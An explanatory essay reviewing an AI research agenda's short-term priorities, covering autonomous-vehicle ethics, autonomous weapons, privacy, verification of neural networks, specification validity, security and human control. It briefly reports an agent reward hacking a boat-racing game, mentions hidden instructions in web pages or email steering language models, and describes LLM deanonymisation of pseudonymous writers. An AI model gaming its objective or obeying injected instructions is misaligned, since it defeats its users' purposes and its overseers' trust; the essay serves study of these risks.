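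The Moral Machine, an online survey that Edmond Awad and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2018, collected nearly 40 million answers about who should die when a car's brakes fail. Participants tended to spare people over animals, larger groups over smaller ones and the young over the old, though the strength of these preferences varied between cultures. The survey was an impressive way to engage the public, as the agenda had asked, but its volunteers were not a representative sample. Real cars also seldom have to choose between two certain deaths, and the survey gives almost no guidance on the slight risks they constantly have to weigh, such as when deciding how much room to give a cyclist or how fast to drive past a school.

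Germany has gone furthest in setting national standards for such trade-offs. Its 2021 law on autonomous driving requires the car's accident-avoidance system to put human life above other interests and forbids it to weigh people by personal characteristics. This settles most of the Moral Machine's dilemmas but not the agenda's question of how to weigh a slight risk to human life against other costs, because a car that gave human life absolute priority, however slight the risk, could never drive.

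### Autonomous weapons

Weapons are often intended to harm people, and product liability does not apply to them because, as Vladeck remarks, the law of war takes precedence. Russell and colleagues ask whether lethal autonomous weapons could comply with humanitarian law, and cite Churchill and Ulfstein (2000), an article about the institutions of environmental treaties. Humanitarian law requires attackers to distinguish soldiers from civilians and to avoid civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the military advantage they expect. A machine might be able to comply when attacking submarines in open water, where there are few civilians to mistake for the target. In a city, it would have to weigh civilian lives against military advantage, and nobody has an exchange rate for that, not even a disputed one like the value of a statistical life.

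The agenda also asks whether anyone can define autonomy precisely enough to ban autonomous weapons. The US Department of Defense counts a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. A ban using this definition would arguably outlaw guns that navies rely on and have used against incoming missiles for decades. Britain once reserved the term for machines able to understand a commander's broader intentions. No weapon of the time could do this, so a ban using that definition would not have applied to any of them.

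The standard of "meaningful human control" avoids the problem by focusing on the people instead of the machine. The campaign group Article 36 popularised the phrase in 2013, but governments have never agreed on what it requires. Consider a drone that circles over an area and dives at any radar it detects. Its operator chose the area, the time and the type of target, but not the particular radar. Whether this is enough control probably depends on facts that a definition would have to specify, such as the size of the area, how long the drone circles, and whether the operator would know if someone parked an ambulance beside the radar.

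Requiring a person to approve each target does not settle the matter either, because someone who approves a target every 20 seconds on a machine's recommendation is formally in charge but may contribute nothing. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a stricter standard in 2018. The system must respond to the relevant human reasons for and against an attack, and at least one person must both understand what the system can do and accept moral responsibility for its effects. This standard explains why rapid approval is not enough, but an inspector would have trouble measuring either condition.

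Russell, Dewey and Tegmark changed their wording on responsibility, and perhaps their view, during 2015. In January, they asked how to fit autonomous weapons into the chain of command so that responsibility and liability would "be distributed". In the December version, both were to "remain associated with specific human actors". The later wording is better for war crimes. Mrs Arnold is no worse off if several companies each pay part of her compensation, as Vladeck proposes, but if a commander, a programmer and a manufacturer each carry a small part of the responsibility for a massacre, a court may find that none of them did enough to be guilty. In December they also added a question about whether oppressors or terrorists would favour such weapons.

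Governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed on 21 November 2026 to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons, after 13 years of discussion. Experts have two years to draft a text. *The Science Diplomat* reported that the governments had not decided whether the text would be legally binding, and that the United States and Russia had resisted binding rules.

The agenda lists six criteria for judging a policy, and a ban on machines that attack people without human approval does badly on the first two, verifiability and enforceability. The same drone can wait for approval or attack without it, depending on its software, and an inspector can't know whether its owner will change that software after the inspection. Investigators could examine records after an attack only if the state agreed to hand them over. Adoption is also unlikely while two major military powers object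 to binding rules.

The ban does better on the remaining criteria. It would reduce risk to the extent that fewer factories made such weapons and fewer of the weapons reached terrorists, though it would not stop a determined government. It need not stifle civilian drones and could adapt to new technology, because it restricts what a machine does rather than how it works.

The agenda does not weight the considerations it lists, so the list cannot settle whether to ban autonomous weapons. A ban can work even when compliance is hard to verify. Governments banned blinding laser weapons in 1995 without any inspection scheme, and armies have largely kept to the ban. But blinding lasers offered little military advantage, and autonomous weapons may offer a great deal. A ban limited to weapons that target people would still allow missile defences and give up less military advantage, so it probably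 has a better chance of success than a ban on all autonomous weapons.

### Privacy, professional ethics and expertise in government

The agenda's privacy question covers what AI can infer from data as well as who collects it. In February 2026 Simon Lermen, Daniel Paleka and colleagues reported that language models could identify people behind pseudonymous online accounts. Their system picked out clues in a person's writing, searched for likely matches and then reasoned about the best candidates. In one test it found up to 68 per cent of the matches, with 90 per cent of its answers correct, while the best older method found almost none. The writers had willingly published every clue, each harmless on its own, so rules about consent to collection would not have helped much. The agenda cites work from 2000 on preserving privacy in data mining by adding random noise to individual records, a method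 better suited to a table of ages and incomes than to a decade of someone's forum posts.

Russell and colleagues also ask what role computer scientists should play in the law and ethics of AI. The Association for Computing Machinery, the field's largest professional society, tells members in its 2018 code of ethics to treat the public good as their central concern, report signs of risk in the systems they work on, and consider whistleblowing if their managers do nothing. The code has little force because the society can expel members but can't stop them from writing software, whereas a doctor who loses a licence can't practise. Collective action has sometimes achieved more. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against the company's work on analysing military drone footage, and Google let the contract lapse. Another company can take over such a contract, though, so a protest is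 more likely to change who does the work than to stop it.

The agenda mentions the Federal Robotics Commission, which Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, proposed in 2014 to bring expertise into government. Calo wanted a small body of specialists to advise other agencies, lawmakers and courts, and did not propose giving it the power to license or forbid anything. By December 2026 members of Congress had gone much further. *Transformer*, a publication on AI policy, described three major proposals, none of them yet law, that would each create a regulator within the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous AI models. These regulators would need the kind of experts Calo wanted to gather, and would have to compete for them with the companies they regulate. They would cover the most advanced AI models, but most of the questions in this part of the agenda,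 from Mrs Arnold's compensation to the use of a drone that circles over a radar, would stay with courts, transport departments and defence ministries.

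## Verification, validity, security and human control

The computer-science part of the short-term priorities is about building machines that do not cause harm, whereas courts and regulators mostly act after harm has occurred. Russell and colleagues write that a designer would like to prove theorems of the form "if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the machine's behaviour satisfies requirements ψ".

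For a robot vacuum cleaner, φ might be that the floor has no stairs, and ψ that the robot visits every part of the floor. The four areas of research cover different failures:

| Area | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | The theorem is false, or nobody can prove it | A programming error makes the robot miss a corner |
| Validity | φ is false, or ψ is not what people want | The house has stairs, or the robot visits every corner and leaves the dirt there |
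| Security | Somebody manipulates the machine | A stranger takes over the robot's camera |
| Control | People cannot correct the machine while it runs | The owner presses stop and the robot carries on |

Security overlaps with validity because an attacker can make φ false on purpose. Designers may be able to accept a coincidence that would break an assumption once in a century, but not if an attacker can arrange it tomorrow.

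### Verification

The agenda's main example of success is seL4, an operating-system kernel, which is the core program that allocates a computer's memory and processor time. In 2009, Gerwin Klein and colleagues reported that they had specified how the kernel should respond to every request and proved, with a computer checking each step, that about 8,700 lines of C code behave that way. Their assumptions, φ, were mainly that the compiler translates the code faithfully, the hardware works as documented, and about 600 lines of low-level code are correct.

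A learning robot has no such formal description φ of its environment, because its designers would have to describe every kitchen, pet and wet floor it might encounter. Its behaviour also depends on numbers set during training, which nobody chose for reasons that could be used in a proof.

Russell and colleagues suggest proving only that the machine acts correctly given the information it has. A carmaker might prove that a car brakes whenever its software registers a cyclist ahead. The proof would still be valid if the software failed to detect a cyclist at dusk, so the hard problem lies in the part of the car that learned to recognise cyclists.

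For learned parts, the agenda turns to statistical guarantees. Suppose a learner searches a finite set H of possible models and finds one that makes no mistakes on m training examples. The number of examples needed to trust that model follows in three steps:

1. A bad model, with an error rate above ε, gets all m examples right with probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm).
2. H contains |H| models, so the probability that any bad one gets every example right is below |H|e^(−εm).
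3. To keep that probability at or below δ, the learner needs m ≥ (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ)).

A network with a million parameters of 32 bits each has 2^32,000,000 possible settings, so ln|H| is about 22.2 million. The learner needs about 22 billion examples for 99% confidence (δ = 0.01) that its error rate is at most one in a thousand (ε = 0.001). Russell and colleagues call such sample sizes "prohibitively large", and a million parameters is tiny by 2026 standards.

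The bound is very pessimistic because it treats every parameter setting as a separate risk, although many settings compute the same function and training reaches only a few of them. It also has to hold for the worst possible data. Testing the finished network on fresh examples takes far less data. Because there is only one model to consider, ln|H| is zero, and about 4,600 examples without a mistake are enough.

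However, both calculations require the examples to be independent draws from the same conditions the machine will meet in use. A robot breaks this assumption whenever it moves, because its actions affect what it sees next. An error rate of one in a thousand is also far too high for many purposes. A company would need about 460 million miles without a death to show by driving alone, with 99% confidence, that a car causes fewer than one death per 100 million miles. Strictly speaking, it would have to start again after each change to the software.

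Proving that training software does the right mathematics is more manageable. Selsam, Liang and Dill (2017) did so for Certigrad in *Developing Bug-Free Machine Learning Systems With Formal Mathematics*, with a grant from FLI. Certigrad computes gradients, which show how to adjust each parameter to reduce a network's error, and is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks proofs. Errors in such software are hard to notice, because poor data can also make a network train badly.

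For example, if a programmer writes 1/(1 + e^x) as the gradient of ln(1 + e^x), Lean reduces the required proof to the equation 1/(1 + e^x) = e^x/(1 + e^x). The right-hand side is the correct gradient, and the equation is false for every x except zero, which exposes the mistake.

Certigrad's main theorem is that the gradients it samples at random are correct on average. The proof uncovered two errors in a short piece of code, as well as missing conditions in the specification. In a test on handwritten digits, Certigrad took only 7% longer per pass through the data than Google's TensorFlow. But the theorem assumes exact real numbers, whereas computers round them. Certigrad was also fast because an unverified library did most of the arithmetic.

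George, Cruden and colleagues (2026) have a similar aim in *TORCHLEAN* and handle rounding explicitly, with a bit-by-bit model of 32-bit arithmetic. They proved that their system, TorchLean, computes correct gradients for any network built from supported operations, provided the rule for each operation is correct. That proof uses exact numbers, without rounding, and the proofs don't cover code for graphics processors. Explicit rounding is also slow. One stage of refining a neural controller took about 0.015 seconds in ordinary Python and 1,212 seconds in TorchLean, roughly 80,000 times as long.

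Correct training software can still produce a bad network, so other researchers try to prove properties of the finished network. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports how well current tools do this. Each instance in the competition consists of a network, conditions on its inputs and outputs, and a time limit. In a typical instance, the tool must determine whether changing each pixel of one picture by up to 1/255 of the brightness range could change the network's label. A proof covers every such change, but only to that picture. Control networks with only two to six inputs allow much broader guarantees, and some instances cover every state within the system's operating range.

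The networks ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million. The best tool settled 3,164 of the 3,373 instances in the main track, or 94%, by proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182. The participants voted on which sets of instances to include, so this share is not a success rate for networks in general. The largest network appeared in only 18 instances, some of which changed just a few pixels. One image classifier, trained to make proofs easier, labelled 84% of its test pictures correctly, but the best tool could guarantee the correct label under small changes for only 66%.

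A proof that holds in exact arithmetic can fail on a real computer because of rounding. Suppose a network's exact score for "stop sign" always beats the next label by at least 0.0000001. A rounding error of 0.0000002 in the car's computer could reverse the order. George and colleagues cite 2020 work in which Kai Jia and Martin Rinard used such errors to defeat networks that had been proved robust. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that narrowly missed the stated conditions, so a proof and a counterexample could both count as correct. Since 2026, a counterexample has overturned a proof only if it meets the conditions exactly on a reference version of the network.

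Verification tools can also be wrong. Ladner and colleagues list 94 incorrect or unsupported answers from the fourth-placed tool and one from the winner. The runner-up, which researchers built in two months with Anthropic's Claude Code, settled 3,108 instances and does not appear on the list. AI may therefore make verification much less work, but someone still has to check the tools. TorchLean can check some of their results, though on 30 digit-recognition instances it confirmed only 6, while an unverified tool reported 13.

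### Validity

Russell and colleagues illustrate a wrong requirement with a vacuum cleaner that has to collect as much dirt as possible and can empty its own container. Suppose the floor holds 100 grams of dirt, the robot collects 10 grams a minute, and emptying the container takes a minute. After an hour, the two strategies compare as follows:

| | Cleans once and stops | Keeps dumping the dirt and collecting it again |
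|---|---|---|
| Dirt collected | 100 g | 550 g |
| Dirt left on the floor | 0 g | 50 g |

The dumping robot does more than five times as well if the goal is to collect dirt, but worse if the goal is a clean floor, as the agenda recommends. This better goal still has gaps. If it applies only at the end of the hour, the robot can still dump dirt partway through, and if it covers only the floor, the robot can blow the dust onto the shelves.

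A false assumption φ causes a different failure. Suppose the designers assume that every small object on the floor is dirt, and prove that the robot removes all small objects. When an earring falls on the floor, the robot meets its requirement by removing it. A sensor that recognises jewellery would help here, whereas better equipment would make the dumping robot's failure worse by letting it dump faster.

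FLI funded work on both problems. One project aimed to build systems that detect when their assumptions fail and switch to a safe fallback. Another studied programs that write other programs from a user's description. If a user asks for a word that starts with "a", such a program might return "a", which fits the request but is probably useless.

Nobody can prove that a specification matches what people want, because a proof connects formal statements and what people want is not a formal statement. Writing it down formally would produce another specification, open to the same doubt. But partial checks are possible. Attempting a proof can reveal missing conditions, as it did for Certigrad. The seL4 researchers later proved that their specification prevents programs from reading or changing each other's data without permission, a property that is easier to judge than a full description of the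 kernel. A similar check would catch the dumping robot, but only if somebody thought to include the state of the floor.

Even a good ethical standard may be too slow to use. Russell and colleagues take this point from Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen, who argue that the amount of computation a standard requires matters when choosing one. If there are 20 people around a car and each might react in five ways, there are about 95 trillion combinations to consider. At 50 kilometres an hour, the car travels 14 metres every second it spends on the calculation. It needs a simpler rule, such as braking in its lane and swerving only into empty space. A proof that the car follows this rule would not show how often the rule departs from the original standard.

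Learning systems can find gaps in a specification that their designers missed. This is usually called reward hacking, which means passing the test for a task while defeating its purpose. In *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild*, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei (2016) described an agent that OpenAI had trained to play a boat-racing game. The game gives points for hitting targets along the course, and the researchers assumed that a high score would reflect success in the race. The agent circled in a lagoon, hitting the same three targets each time they reappeared. It never finished the race but scored about 20% higher than human players on average. The score was a wrong ψ, as dirt collected was for the vacuum cleaner.

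### Security

Russell and colleagues connect security with verification because many attacks exploit ordinary bugs. One example is Heartbleed, a 2014 flaw in widely used encryption software. An attacker could send a short message, claim that it was much longer, and receive whatever lay next to it in the server's memory. This could not have happened if the software had been proven memory-safe, meaning that it never reads outside the memory set aside for a task. Their other example, a 2014 flaw in the program Bash, is less convincing. Bash ran commands hidden in data that it should only have stored, and memory safety alone does not prevent that.

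Attackers and defenders can also use AI to find bugs, as the agenda expected. In *From Naptime to Big Sleep* (2024), Google researchers reported that their AI agent had found an exploitable memory flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program. SQLite's developers fixed it the same day, before the faulty code appeared in an official release.

The same search could have helped a criminal. The defenders benefited because they looked first, and because nobody was yet using an official version with the flaw. If people are already using the flawed software, they all have to install the fix before attackers strike, so finding bugs quickly is not enough to make AI favour the defenders.

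The agenda does not discuss attacks that exploit what a model has learned and need no bug in the software. An attacker can alter an input so that the model misclassifies it, or plant misleading examples in the training data. With language models, an attacker can hide instructions in a web page or email that the model will read. A verified kernel like seL4 would not stop these attacks, because the code runs as intended.

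This omission is surprising because researchers had shown by 2013 that tiny changes to a picture could fool image classifiers. The agenda's definition of security, preventing manipulation by unauthorised parties, is broad enough to include such attacks. FLI also funded work on them in 2015. One project planned tools to test how easily attackers could evade a learned model or poison its training data, and another studied why image networks fail after changes too small for people to see. The proofs in the verification competition offer some protection against small changes, but few of them would cover a sticker on a road sign, which can change a few pixels by a lot.

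### Control

In the short-term half of the agenda, the main obstacle to control is human attention. The long-term half covers machines that resist being switched off. Apart from the dispute over meaningful human control of weapons, Russell and colleagues concentrate on how an automated car should return control to its driver and how people and computers should divide work.

Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, asked 26 drivers in a simulator to take back control when there was no emergency. The median time was about 4.6 seconds for those watching the road and 6.1 seconds for those reading. The slowest took almost 26 seconds. At 70 miles an hour, a car travels about 190 metres in 6.1 seconds and 800 metres in 26.

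People react faster in an emergency, but a driver who grabs the wheel quickly may not yet understand what is happening. The experiment was small, but the range of times is a problem for any design that depends on a quick handover. The car has to detect well in advance that it is about to leave the conditions it can handle, or be able to stop safely by itself. Robotaxis avoid the handover problem because they have no driver, but they must therefore be able to stop safely by themselves.

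Combining a person's judgment with a computer's is also hard. Suppose an AI system diagnoses 90 of 100 patients correctly and a doctor diagnoses 80. The team gets 80 right if the doctor always overrules the system when they disagree, and 90 if the doctor never does. It does better than 90 only if the doctor can tell which of the system's answers are wrong.

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed 106 experiments that compared people, AI systems and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. It did 0.46 standard deviations better than people alone when people were better than the AI, but 0.54 worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

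As AI improves, more tasks will probably fall into the second group, where keeping a person involved lowers average accuracy. Human involvement may still be worthwhile if it can prevent a rare disaster, even though preventing it would hardly change an average over a few hundred routine cases. One research question in the agenda is how to reserve human judgment for the decisions where it is most valuable. Very few of the experiments tested this, because in most of them the person and the AI worked on the same decision instead of on separate parts of the task.
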